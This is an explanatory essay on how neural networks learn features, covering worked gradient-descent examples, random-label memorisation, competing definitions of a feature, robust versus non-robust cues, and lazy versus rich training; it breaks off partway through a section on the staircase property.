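# Features in neural networks: what training extracts from data, and whether it holds on new data

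## What training does, and what counts as new data

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns a list of numbers, such as the pixel values of a photograph, into an output, such as a score for each of ten kinds of object. The function contains adjustable numbers, from a handful in textbook examples to many billions in current systems. A training procedure sets them by working through examples, often ones that people have already labelled with the right answer. Researchers often describe this as extracting features, or patterns, from data. If training has extracted patterns that really go with dogs, the network should recognise a dog that appears in none of the training photographs. How accurate this description is, though, is a separate question from how well the network recognises dogs in photographs that differ in kind from the training ones.

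### Layers, weights and loss

A network consists of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies each number from the layer below by a weight, adds the results and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. One common function replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive sums unchanged. The result is the unit's activation, and the list of activations in a layer for a given input is that layer's representation of the input. Layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers. The task specifies the inputs and the correct outputs, but not what the hidden units should do.

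Training needs a measure of error, called the loss, which is large when the network's outputs are far from the right answers (the labels) and small when they are close. Gradient descent reduces the loss in small steps. At each step, it calculates how the loss would change if each weight rose slightly, then moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The step size, or learning rate, sets how far the weights move. Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, compares this to finding the bottom of a valley in the dark by letting a ball roll a little, stopping it, and letting it roll again. The ball may settle in a dip that is not the lowest point. In practice, each step usually uses a small random batch of examples, which takes less computation and makes it easier to escape such dips.

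### One training step by hand

The smallest useful case is a network with no hidden layer. Suppose it is trained on four examples, each with a label of +1 or −1 and two cues that are also +1 or −1. Cue 1 matches the label in all four examples, and cue 2 matches it in three.

| Example | Label | Cue 1 | Cue 2 | Cue 1 × label | Cue 2 × label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
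| 2 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| 3 | −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| 4 | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |

The model computes a score s = w₁ × cue 1 + w₂ × cue 2 and predicts +1 if the score is positive. A standard loss for one example with label y is the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−ys)), and the loss for the whole set is the average over the four examples. If both weights start at zero, every score is 0 and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. The slope of the loss with respect to each weight is then minus one half of the average of cue times label. That average is 1 for cue 1 and (1 + 1 + 1 − 1)/4 = 0.5 for cue 2. With a step size of 1, the weights become 0.5 and 0.25. The loss drops to about 0.43, and the model already classifies all four examples correctly.

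So the first step weights each cue by its correlation with the label. Correlation here means the average product of cue and label, without first subtracting the means as statisticians usually do. This result doesn't depend on the logistic loss, since Hanada's algebra for linear regression gives the same first step for squared error, up to a constant.

In later steps, examples that the model fits poorly count for more, and the worst fit is example 4, where cue 2 points the wrong way. After a second step, the weights are about 0.85 for cue 1 and 0.38 for cue 2. If the steps continue indefinitely, the weight on cue 1 grows without limit while the weight on cue 2 levels off near 0.55, even though cue 1 alone is enough to classify every example. This happens because the calculation uses only the agreement between cue and label, not the reason for it.

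### How hidden layers build new cues

A model that only weights given cues cannot learn some rules. Suppose the label is +1 exactly when the two cues differ (exclusive or). Each cue then agrees with the label in two of the four cases, so its average product with the label is zero, and gradient descent starting from zero weights never changes them. No other weights classify all four cases correctly either, because when the cases are plotted as the corners of a square, the two labels lie on opposite diagonals and no straight line separates them.

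A hidden layer removes the difficulty. In Hanada's construction, one hidden unit switches on when at least one cue is on, and another switches on unless both cues are on. Neither property is in the list of inputs, but once the network has computed them, an output unit can use a simple weighted sum to check that both hidden units are on, which gives the right answer in all four cases. The network needs the nonlinear function because, as Hanada shows, two layers without it reduce algebraically to one.

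Hanada picks those weights by hand. Finding them by training is harder, because the training data has no labels for what a hidden unit should output. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) set out the method that made this routine. A forward pass computes all the activations. A backward pass then applies the chain rule of calculus, starting from the output, to calculate how each hidden unit affects the loss and, from that, the slope for every weight. The starting weights are small random numbers, because hidden units that began identical would receive identical corrections and stay identical.

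### From hand-made features to learned ones

For a long time, people designed features by hand. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on game-playing systems, describes researchers going through a dataset example by example and writing small programs to recognise lines, squares, circles and angles. The perceptron, an early trainable network, also had "feature analysers" between its input and output, but its designers fixed the connections into them by hand.

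Rumelhart and colleagues claimed that hidden units trained with their method "come to represent important features of the task domain". They supported this with two small networks. The first had to detect whether a row of six on-off inputs was symmetrical about its middle, which no weighting of the individual inputs can do. After 1,425 passes through the 64 possible rows, the network solved this with just two hidden units. Each gave equal and opposite weights to mirror-image positions, so the inputs from a symmetrical row cancelled to zero and left both units off.

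The second network stored two family trees of the same shape, one English and one Italian, with twelve people in each. Given a person and a relationship (Colin, aunt), it had to produce the right relatives. The researchers trained it on 100 of the 104 possible facts and then examined the weights. One hidden unit mainly separated English from Italian people, another tracked generation, and a third tracked the branch of the family. The input didn't make any of this explicit, since each person just had a separate unit. The network also got the four remaining facts right. Four facts is a very small test, and the unit labels are the researchers' interpretation of the weights, but the experiment contains both parts of the later argument: units that compute something nobody specified, and correct answers on cases outside the training set.

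Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, trace the inspection of learned features back to the image networks of the 2010s. The best-known pictures of such features come from Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*. They trained a convolutional network, which applies the same small detectors at every position in an image, on 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories. For a sample of detectors, they found the nine strongest responses across a separate set of images and projected each back to the pixels that had caused it. Detectors in the second layer responded to corners and edges, those in the third to textures such as mesh, and those in the fourth to parts such as dogs' faces and birds' legs. The fifth layer had detectors for whole objects, such as keyboards and dogs. One fifth-layer detector responded to images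 whose foregrounds had little in common, and the projection showed that it was responding to the grass in the background.

The method has a known bias towards emphasising the edges in the input image, according to the survey *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018). But Zeiler and Fergus checked the projection by covering the region it had picked out, and the detector's activity fell sharply. *The New Associationism* (2026) notes that it is less clear whether the progression from edges to objects has a counterpart in every field where deep networks succeed.

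### The claim, and what would count against it

The feature-extraction claim has two parts. The first is that training changes the hidden layers so that they compute properties of the input that help predict the label, without a designer specifying those properties. The second is that the network does well on new inputs because of those properties. "Feature" here means a property of the input that a network computes and can use, though researchers also use narrower definitions. The claim is close to the standard view. *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks* (2026) describes feature learning as "widely credited" for the success of deep networks, and contrasts it with kernel methods, which only weight a fixed set of features. How networks learn features is much less settled. *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering* (2026) cites many experiments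 in which networks build up structured representations, but adds that the field lacks a simple predictive account of how they select and combine features across layers.

Two findings would count against the claim. One is memorising, in which the network stores its training examples individually and keeps nothing that applies to new ones. The other is lazy training, in which the network fits the data while its internal features barely change. This is mathematically possible. *Lecture notes* (2026) on the theory of wide networks describe a limit in which the internal structure depends only on the inputs and not on the labels.

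### Networks can fit meaningless labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues ran the standard experiment on memorising in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016). They replaced every label in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with a random one. One frog might now be labelled a truck and the next a ship. No property of the images predicts such labels, so a network can fit them only by storing them. The team then trained four ordinary networks with the usual settings. On the true labels, all four reached 100% accuracy on the training images without data augmentation or weight decay. Both are common aids against memorising: data augmentation adds randomly cropped or recoloured copies of the images, and weight decay penalises large weights.

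| Network | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (small version) | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Fully connected, 3 hidden layers | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| Fully connected, 1 hidden layer | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy. Training on random labels took only a small constant factor longer than training on true ones. On ImageNet, the much larger collection that Zeiler and Fergus also used, a bigger network fitted 95.20% of about a million random labels drawn from 1,000 categories, without retuning. Networks also fitted CIFAR-10 labels when the researchers replaced the photographs with random noise.

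This means that a network can get all its training examples right without finding what they have in common, so a perfect fit does not show that it has extracted features. Networks trained on true labels do more than memorise, though. The small Inception network classified 85.75% of new images correctly, which a lookup table of the training images could not do. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likewise takes the result to mean that a bound based on the architecture alone is usually too weak to explain why deep networks generalise, not that they cannot. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) presents the puzzle in similar terms, since the same network with the same near-perfect fit has low error on new data in one case and high error in the other.

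The techniques for discouraging memorisation don't explain the difference either. Using both gave a useful but modest gain in Inception's test accuracy, from 85.75% to 89.05%.

In perhaps the most informative version of the experiment, Zhang and colleagues corrupted only some of the labels. The networks still fitted every training label, and their error on new images rose steadily with the share of random labels. Evidently a single network can learn the real pattern in part of the data and memorise the rest. Finding memorisation in a network therefore does not rule out feature extraction, or vice versa.

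Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020), in *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, found that networks extract some features even when every label is random. They proved that, for normally distributed inputs, the first-layer weights align with the principal components of the data, the uncorrelated directions along which the inputs vary. They measured the same alignment on CIFAR-10. Networks first trained on random labels could later learn a second set of images faster than networks starting from scratch, even after the researchers corrected for the growth in the size of the weights. Under other settings, training on random labels first hurt later learning because the later layers had specialised to those labels. The alignment involves only the images, so it supports a weaker claim than the one above, which was about properties that predict the label.

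Small and medium-sized models, at least, can store only a limited and measurable amount of data. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) reports that GPT-type models trained on random data, which has no pattern to find, stored about 3.6 bits per adjustable number. On real text, models memorised until they reached that capacity, then memorised particular examples less and began to generalise. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found about 0.78 bits in a random-label experiment on another family of models, so the figure evidently depends on the set-up. Both results suggest that a network trained on far more data than it can store has to find regularities to keep reducing its loss.

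None of this bears directly on lazy training. High test accuracy does not rule it out, since Zhang and colleagues also found that kernel methods, which use features fixed in advance, can do well on new examples from small datasets. Finding out whether a network's internal features changed requires either mathematical analysis or examining the network itself.

### Three meanings of "new data"

Every test accuracy in the table above was measured on one kind of new image. People use "new data" to mean at least three things, and a network can do well on one and poorly on another.

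New data can be **fresh draws from the training distribution**, which is the source that the training examples came from, with all its frequencies and correlations. Researchers normally set aside part of a dataset before training and test on that part. Inception's 85.75% on CIFAR-10 was measured this way. The test images were new to the network, but they came from the same collection, so they had the same classes and kinds of background and reflected the habits of the same people who assembled it. Hanada warns that even this modest test becomes unreliable if researchers use the test score to choose between designs, because the choice then fits the test set too. Researchers usually avoid this by using a third, separate set to make such choices.

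In a **distribution shift**, the new inputs come from a source that differs from the training distribution. Hanada imagines a training set in which several pictures of Siberian huskies have snow in the background, so training might settle on the misleading pattern "snow, therefore dog". That pattern would keep working on new pictures from the same collection, but it would fail on huskies on a beach or cats in the snow. The snow feature is the same in both tests, and only the link between snow and dogs has changed. Similarly, cue 2 in the worked example is harmless while cue 1 outweighs it, but it can cause errors on inputs where cue 1 is missing and cue 2 no longer tracks the label.

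Some reports of success under a shift in the data involve further training. Zeiler and Fergus found that their network "generalizes well" to two other photograph collections, Caltech-101 and Caltech-256, after they retrained its final classifier on each. This is good evidence that the features below the classifier were useful on other collections, but it doesn't test how the original network performs on unfamiliar inputs without retraining.

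**Deliberate alteration of inputs.** Someone deliberately changes an input that the network handles correctly. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball. The network's top answer remained "pomeranian" for most positions of the square, but became "tennis ball" when the square covered the dog's face. A person might well hesitate over that picture too, since the square hides the most informative part of the dog. The more troubling alterations are adversarial examples, which are slight, deliberately chosen changes that make the network misclassify the image.

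## What the word "feature" means

So far, "feature" has meant a property of the input that a network computes and can use. Some researchers instead use the word for any function of the input, others for a direction in a network's activations, and others for a step in the algorithm that the network carries out. The definition matters because a statement such as "this network has learned a feature for dogs" can be true under one definition and false under another.

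### Four definitions

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019), a study of why tiny alterations mislead image classifiers, gives the most permissive definition. It defines a feature as any function from the possible inputs to the real numbers. Examples include how furry an image is, the brightness of its top-left pixel, and a random weighted sum of all its pixels. For convenience, the paper shifts and scales each function to have mean zero and variance one over the training distribution.

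This definition is convenient for proofs because nobody has to decide which functions are meaningful. But it makes it trivially true that networks compute features. A network with random weights computes thousands of them before training starts, and a network that undergoes lazy training has as many as any other. The interesting questions are then which features the network relies on and whether training changed them.

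Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, found this definition too loose. They argued that "cat" and "car" seem to be features, while "cat plus car" and "cat minus car" look like mixtures of features, even though all four are equally good functions. They also considered limiting the word to properties that people understand, but objected that AlphaFold, a system that predicts how proteins fold, might rely on a chemical structure that no one understands yet.

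Elhage and colleagues settled on defining a feature as a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron (a single unit). Their example is the curve detector, which recurs in sufficiently sophisticated vision networks. The definition is meant to handle units that respond to several unrelated properties, perhaps because the layer stores more features than it has units (superposition). Each of those properties still counts as a feature if a larger network would give it its own unit. They call the definition "slightly circular" and say they aren't very attached to it. It is also hard to apply, because it depends on a larger network that may not exist.

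Barez and colleagues instead define a feature by what researchers can measure and change. In their definition, a concept is a distinct, reusable unit of information that stays the same across contexts. For example, "financial institution" is a single concept, even though the word "bank" can also mean the side of a river. A feature for a concept is a geometric structure among the activations, such as a direction, that meets two conditions. Its activation must predict the presence or expression of the concept, and changing it must change the behaviour associated with the concept. For example, a unit would qualify as a feature for "blue" if it responded strongly to the word "blue" and hardly at all to other words, and if turning it up or down shifted the output towards or away from blue things.

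The two conditions need different evidence, as *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) illustrates with refusals by language models. If the activations in one layer predict whether a model will refuse a request, refusal can be read from that layer, but something in an earlier layer might be influencing both the activations and the refusal. If researchers overwrite the activations and the refusal rate changes, they have learned that intervening there affects refusal under the conditions they tested. They haven't shown that they have found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the intervention would work on new kinds of prompt. Barez and colleagues accept this limit, and say that a direction that controls refusal may be only one of several structures involved in it.

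Under the strictest definition, a feature is a primitive step, or basic variable, of the algorithm that the network implements. Finding features is then like decompiling software, which means recovering readable source code from machine instructions. But there may be no single correct algorithm to recover. For example, researchers have studied small networks that learn to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by a fixed number. They first described one layer as multiplying sines and cosines, and supported this by checking every possible input. A later hypothesis was that the layer obtains each product from the difference between two squares, using the identity xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4. A still later analysis found that the layer approximates a trigonometric integral. The original account described what the layer achieves but didn't explain how. Since one layer of a toy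 network took this much work to explain, claims to have found the primitives of a large network need a good deal of evidence.

Two test cases show how far apart the definitions are.

| Definition of a feature | Does a random weighted sum of pixels count? | Does a property count if it is readable from the activations but has no effect on the output? |
|---|---|---|
| Any function of the input (Ilyas and colleagues) | Yes | Yes |
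| A property to which a large enough network would dedicate a unit (Elhage and colleagues) | Almost certainly not | Possibly |
| A structure that predicts a concept and affects its expression (Barez and colleagues) | No, unless it happens to match a concept | No |
| A primitive step of the network's algorithm | Only if the network computes with it | No |

### The property and what represents it

Part of the confusion arises because researchers use "feature" for two different things. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) separates them with a standard distinction from the philosophy of mind. The *vehicle* is the thing inside the system that represents something, such as a unit or a direction. The *content* is what it represents, such as a curve, the Golden Gate Bridge or positive sentiment. Elhage and colleagues define features as contents,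 while Barez and colleagues define them as vehicles. Neither definition is wrong, but asking where a feature is makes sense only if it is a vehicle, and asking whether it is present in a photograph normally treats it as a content.

Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, keep the two apart in their notation. A feature is a pattern in the input that a layer encodes, and a feature vector is the direction that encodes it. On the common assumption that features correspond to directions, a layer's representation of an input x is a sum:

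a(x) = f₁(x)φ₁ + f₂(x)φ₂ + …

Here a(x) is the list of activations, f₁(x) is how strongly the first pattern is present in the input, and φ₁ is the direction that encodes it. The function f₁ may be complicated, since it can take many layers to work out whether a picture contains a dog. Only the step from the strengths to the activations is a simple sum.

The distinction matters for new data because a feature can stop working in several ways. In the husky example, the vehicle still tracks its content, snow, but snow is no longer informative. In other cases, the later layers may become unable to read the vehicle. Masip and colleagues describe this in networks that learn one task after another. If training on a second task rotates the direction for "yellow" while the later weights still read the old direction, the layer continues to represent yellow but the network can't use it properly.

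Researchers can also be wrong about what a feature represents. Williams and colleagues ask what makes a representation stand for cats, as opposed to dogs or cat-shaped things. If every cat-shaped thing in the training photographs is a cat, no measurement on those photographs can separate "cat" from "cat-shaped". That requires showing the network something cat-shaped that isn't a cat, such as a cushion. Joshi and colleagues make a similar point with two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, which look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet. Labelling a unit by what it responded to in one collection of images is therefore partly a guess about how it will respond to others.

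### One network, three lists of features

People who agree on how a network works may still disagree about how many features it has. In a toy example from discussions among interpretability researchers, an image model classifies pictures as showing a red egg, a red cube, a blue egg or a blue cube. One of its layers represents colour along one direction and shape along another, and the next layer combines the two to identify the object. Other cues, such as a furry or slightly translucent surface, have a small influence. A researcher has looked at the model's behaviour on twenty pictures.

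The layer seems to have two main features, redness and cubeness. If red and cube each count as +1, and blue and egg as −1, a red egg produces the activations (+1, −1). In the sum above, that is +1 times the colour direction (1, 0) plus −1 times the shape direction (0, 1).

But we can just as correctly say that the layer has four features, one for each kind of object. The direction for "red egg" is then (1, −1), and a red egg activates that feature at strength 1 while the other three stay at zero. The activations are identical, and the description is still a sum of directions. A researcher could even list twenty features, one per picture, and reproduce the network's behaviour on all twenty pictures exactly, including the effects of fur and translucence.

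These lists lie along a spectrum from memorisation, through case analysis, to computational primitives. A memorised list records what the network does with each input. Case analysis sorts the inputs into groups that the network treats alike, as software testers do when they try one input of each kind because they can't try them all. Computational primitives are the variables that the algorithm works with. The two-feature list counts as a list of primitives only because the example stipulates how the network works. "Memorisation" here refers to the description, so a researcher can write out a memorised list even for a network that has found a general rule.

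All three kinds of description have their uses. No rule predicts celebrities' dates of birth, so a network that outputs them correctly has probably stored them one by one, and one feature per fact is the right level of detail. Case analysis helps with testing. If the model's internals behave alike within each group, such as red eggs, then we need to check only four groups to find out whether small changes to an input can cause errors.

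The lists are not equally good on new data, though. The twenty-item list gives no prediction for a twenty-first picture, while the four-item list predicts that the model will treat a new red egg like the old ones. If none of the twenty pictures had shown a red cube, a list of cases drawn from them would have no entry for red cubes, but the two-feature list would still predict the activations (+1, +1). Finding the primitives therefore helps predict what a network will do with unfamiliar combinations. Automatic methods won't necessarily find them. A sparse autoencoder, which rewrites activations using only a few active features at a time, might well produce the four-item list, because that list needs only one active feature per picture.

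Williams and colleagues use similar cases to argue against what they call the "One True Decomposition". Biologists study both a neuron's firing and the ion channels that cause it, without asking which is the real mechanism. When a larger sparse autoencoder splits one feature into several narrower ones, many researchers take it as a sign that the true features are still undiscovered. Williams and colleagues think this may be a mistake, and would judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. This seems right, but it doesn't make the choice a matter of taste, because one list of features can clearly be better than another for a given purpose, such as predicting the response to red cubes.

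### Useful and robustly useful features

Ilyas and colleagues allow any function to be a feature, so they need some way to grade them. They take inputs x with labels y, where each label is +1 or −1, from a distribution D. A feature f is *ρ-useful*, for some ρ above zero, if

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ,

where E stands for the average over D. This is the same average product of cue and label that determined the first training step in the worked example with two cues. If a feature has a negative average product, flipping its sign makes it useful.

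The second grade allows for an adversary who can alter the input by adding some change δ from a permitted set, such as all changes below a certain size. A feature is *γ-robustly useful*, for some γ above zero, if

E[the lowest value of y · f(x + δ) over the permitted δ] ≥ γ.

A *useful, non-robust* feature clearly passes the first test but fails the second, even with γ set to zero. Whether a feature is robust depends on which changes are permitted. Neither formula measures whether a particular network relies on the feature. Masip and colleagues call the same average product "feature contribution" and pair it with a separate measure of how strongly the weights that read the layer depend on the feature.

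Two invented cues illustrate the formulas. Half of the labels are +1, and each cue is +1 or −1 and is wrong equally often in both classes. Cue A matches the label 90% of the time, and no permitted alteration can change it, so its usefulness and robust usefulness are both 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Cue B matches the label 95% of the time, so its usefulness is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9, but a permitted alteration can always flip it. An adversary will flip it when it is right and leave it alone when it is wrong. The product of cue and label is then always −1, so cue B has a robust usefulness of −1.

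Ordinary training takes no account of that −1 because, as Ilyas and colleagues stress, the standard loss distinguishes features only by their usefulness. If the two cues' errors are independent within each class, training with the logistic loss gives cue A a weight of about 2.20 and cue B a weight of about 2.94 (the natural logarithms of their odds of being right, 9 and 19). Cue B has the larger weight, so it determines the prediction whenever the two disagree. The last column below is for a different source of inputs, where cue B agrees with the label only half the time and cue A is as reliable as before.

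| | Training distribution | Inputs altered by an adversary | New source of inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average product, cue A | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Average product, cue B | 0.9 | −1 | 0 |
| Accuracy of a model trained on both cues | 95% | 0% | 50% |
| Accuracy of a model that uses only cue A | 90% | 90% | 90% |

In the last column, cue B's usefulness drops from 0.9 to zero, even though nobody has tampered with the inputs, cue B is the same function, and the model computes it just as accurately. Usefulness therefore depends on both the feature and the distribution, so a claim that cue B is useful must specify the distribution. A test on fresh draws from the training distribution would not reveal the drop, because it would score the model with both cues five points higher.

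Ilyas and colleagues also describe robust training, which minimises the worst loss that an adversary could cause for each example. In this toy case, any weight on cue B makes the worst loss larger, so robust training would reduce that weight to zero. The model would then score 90% in every column, which is five points lower than before on the training distribution.

I built cue B to fail in both ways, but a cue can fail in only one of them. The snow behind a husky fills much of the picture, so a tiny alteration can't remove it, but snow doesn't help identify a husky on a beach. A faint texture that a tiny alteration can erase might still be a reliable sign of a dog in every photograph.

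Some odd cases also fit the formulas. One is the sum of cue A and a third cue, a coin flip that is unrelated to the label and that a tiny alteration can reverse. Dividing the sum by √2 restores the variance to one. Its usefulness is then 0.8/√2, or about 0.57, and its robust usefulness is (0.8 − 1)/√2, or about −0.14. It therefore counts as a useful, non-robust feature, even though all its usefulness comes from cue A, which is robust. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge this gap between their formulas and the intuitive idea. They argue that their experiments rule out such combinations as the explanation of their results, because classifiers trained on them would not have worked on ordinary images.

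### In what sense a feature is a pattern

People who say that networks extract patterns rarely say what a pattern is. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, proposed a test while defending the reality of beliefs. He used a program to print six frames of 900 dots each. Every frame started from the same five black bars, and the program added random noise, from very little in one frame to so much in another that the bars disappeared. Sending a frame dot by dot takes 900 bits. When there is little noise, describing the bars and then listing the dots that don't fit takes fewer bits. The list grows with the noise, and for the noisiest frame this method saves nothing.

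Dennett concludes that a pattern exists in data if there is a description of the data more efficient than the verbatim list, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". A pattern can therefore be real even if people cannot see it, and he expects creatures with other senses or interests would notice patterns that we miss.

He also explains why the sender can't shorten the message by giving each frame a name and transmitting a single letter. A general system would need a name for every possible frame of 900 dots, and the longest names would take 900 bits. Naming things one by one captures no pattern, and neither does the list of features with one entry per picture or the memorising of random labels by Zhang and colleagues' networks.

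To apply the test to cue B, we need a version in which the receiver already has the images and lacks only the labels. A later account in Dennett's tradition, by Martínez and a colleague, starts from a quantity that suits this case, conditional Kolmogorov complexity. This is the length of the shortest program that produces one set of data when given another. Sending the labels for 1,000 images directly takes 1,000 bits. If the receiver can compute cue B, the sender only has to indicate where it is wrong, which takes about 286 bits with an efficient code. Cue A is wrong twice as often, so indicating its errors takes about 469 bits. The sender must also explain once how to compute the cue, which could take more bits than the cue saves if the cue is complicated and the dataset is small. With enough data, both cues are real patterns by this test, and cue B is the stronger one.

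On the new source, cue B is right half the time, so using it to describe the labels saves nothing and the pattern is gone. On the altered inputs, cue B is wrong every time, so the rule "the label is the opposite of cue B" describes all the labels in very few bits. The altered data therefore contains a perfect pattern, but the model scores 0% because it still applies the old one. We can use Dennett's test to check whether a given body of data contains a regularity, but not whether the next body of data will contain the same one.

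*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020) connects this to a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Something is "grue" if it is green before some future date or blue after it. Every emerald seen so far is both green and grue, but the two properties lead to different predictions about emeralds after that date. The philosopher W. V. Quine answered that evolution has shaped people to notice the kinds of similarity that helped their ancestors survive. Networks have no such ancestry, and Ilyas and colleagues write that, to a classifier, a tail or ears are no more natural than any other equally predictive feature.

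### Signal, noise and artefacts

Cue B predicts the label on new draws too, so it isn't random noise in the training set, even though people can't see it. It also may not be a real property of the things in the pictures. Buckner argues that such a cue could instead be an artefact, a by-product of the way someone recorded or processed the data. Artefacts are familiar from signal processing, and they can be just as predictive as real properties.

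A lens flare in a photograph can be used to work out where the light was coming from, but it isn't part of the scene, and its shape depends on the lens. Buckner describes a similar case from his own life. When he cycled through one particular forest in Germany, sunlight flickering through the trees regularly gave him a visual migraine, which happened nowhere else in the country. The jagged shape in his vision perfectly predicted that he was in that forest, but it wasn't a property of the forest.

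He doesn't think that every feature invisible to people is an artefact. Some birds have an extra type of colour receptor and can see real contrasts in plumage that looks uniformly dull to us. What counts as an artefact also depends on the purpose. For example, the director J. J. Abrams filled a *Star Trek* film with lens flares as part of the effect he wanted.

We can't tell from the numbers alone whether cue B is an artefact. Suppose the task is to tell dogs from cats. Cue B could be a texture in dogs' fur that is too fine for people to notice, which would make it a real property like the plumage. It could also be a faint mark left by the camera that took most of the dog pictures. Either could agree with the label 95% of the time, disappear under a tiny alteration and pass Dennett's test. A fall to 50% agreement in other collections suggests the camera mark, since those pictures come from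 other cameras, but blurry photographs would also hide the fur texture. Even the camera mark would be a good cue if the only aim were to sort the original collection.

Buckner suggests three ways to investigate. One is to work out how each type of artefact arises, as researchers did with the checkerboard patterns that some image generators produce. Another is to train networks of different designs on the same data, because a feature they all find is less likely to be a quirk of one design. That would help if the network's own processing had created cue B, but not if the camera had, because every network trained on those photographs could pick up the cue.

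His remaining suggestion is to intervene. Curing the migraine would not change the forest, which is good evidence that the aura was never part of it. For cue B, the intervention has to be on the animal or the camera, because editing any cue in the picture leaves the dog itself unchanged. Someone could photograph cats with the camera that took the dog pictures. If cue B indicates "dog" in the cat photos, it was tracking the camera.

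## Mathematical results on how training forms features

Whether training creates features or only weights existing ones is partly a question for mathematics. The natural comparison is with kernel methods, which only learn a weight for each feature on a fixed list φ₁, φ₂, …:

f(x) = w₁φ₁(x) + w₂φ₂(x) + …

No weighting of two cues solves exclusive or. But if a designer adds the product of the two cues as a feature, training only has to find the weights. A weight of −1 on the product and zero on everything else gives the right answer in all four cases.

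The list of features can be very long, or even infinite, because the method never has to write it out. It uses only the kernel K(x, x′), the sum of φⱼ(x)φⱼ(x′) over all the features, which measures how similar two inputs are by these features. The prediction for a new input is a weighted sum of its similarities to the m training examples. Finding the weights is a form of linear regression, so the mathematics is much simpler than for a network.

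### Lazy and rich training

A network behaves like a kernel method if its weights stay close to where they started. Let θ be the list of all the weights and θ₀ their starting values. For small changes,

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + (θ₁ − θ₀₁)s₁(x) + (θ₂ − θ₀₂)s₂(x) + …

where s₁(x) is the slope of the output with respect to the first weight, measured at the starting values, and so on. These slopes depend on the input but not on anything that happens during training. Apart from the constant starting output, the right-hand side is therefore a kernel method with one feature per weight. Researchers call its kernel the neural tangent kernel.

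In lazy training, this approximation holds throughout, so training the network amounts to fitting the kernel method. In rich training, the weights move far enough to change the slopes, and the network ends up with different features than it started with.

The scale of a network's output can affect how much training changes its hidden units. Suppose a network has one hidden unit with activation wx, and its output is α(awx − x), where a and w both start at 1 and α is a fixed scale. The output starts at zero, and training must raise it to 2 at x = 1. If α = 1, the product aw has to reach 3, so a and w each grow to about 1.73 and the hidden activation rises by 73%. If α = 100, aw only has to reach 1.02, and the hidden activation rises by about 1%. The network computes the same function, 2x, after training in both cases.

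In larger networks too, scaling the output down pushes training towards the rich regime and scaling it up pushes training towards the lazy one, according to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026). Greater width can also push training towards the lazy regime, because each unit in a wide layer needs to change only slightly. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) describes an infinite-width limit in which the network becomes exactly a kernel method. It adds that not every infinitely wide network is lazy, since the regime depends on how the starting weights and learning rate scale with width.

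Not all training extracts features. In lazy training, the architecture and the random starting weights determine the network's features, and the labels affect only how those features are weighted. *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias* (2026) notes that such a network can still do well on new examples, and credits the result to Chizat and colleagues.

Göring, London and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks*, compared a convolutional network with its own tangent kernel on the photographs in CIFAR-10. The two had similar error on new images until the training set reached roughly 10,000 images. This seems to be because a convolutional kernel already favours smooth patterns within small regions, which suit photographs. So good performance with a modest dataset may owe more to the choice of architecture than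 to anything training extracted.

But networks in practice often operate far from the lazy limit. In *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022) trained two networks to detect glasses in photographs of faces. They froze the first layer of one at its random starting weights and trained every layer of the other. Both fitted the training images equally well. The fully trained network had significantly lower error on test images, and its first-layer weights had come to emphasise the pixels where glasses appear.

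### Why learned features can need less data

The advantage of learning features is clearest in an artificial task. Each input is a list of d numbers, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the label is

f(x) = x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃.

The other d − 3 numbers are irrelevant. *The staircase property* (Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues, 2021) studies functions of this kind, in which each term after the first multiplies an earlier one by a new input.

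Consider a hidden unit that computes σ(w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d), where σ is a smooth nonlinear function. Leaving aside constant factors and whatever the network already predicts, gradient descent changes the weight on x₂ in proportion to the average of

label × σ′ × x₂,

where σ′ is the slope of σ at the unit's current sum. If all the weights start near zero, σ′ is almost the same for every example, so what matters is the average product of the label and x₂. That average is zero, because x₂ appears in the label only in products that are equally often in agreement and disagreement with it. Of all the inputs, only x₁ has a non-zero average product with the label, so the weight on x₁ grows first.

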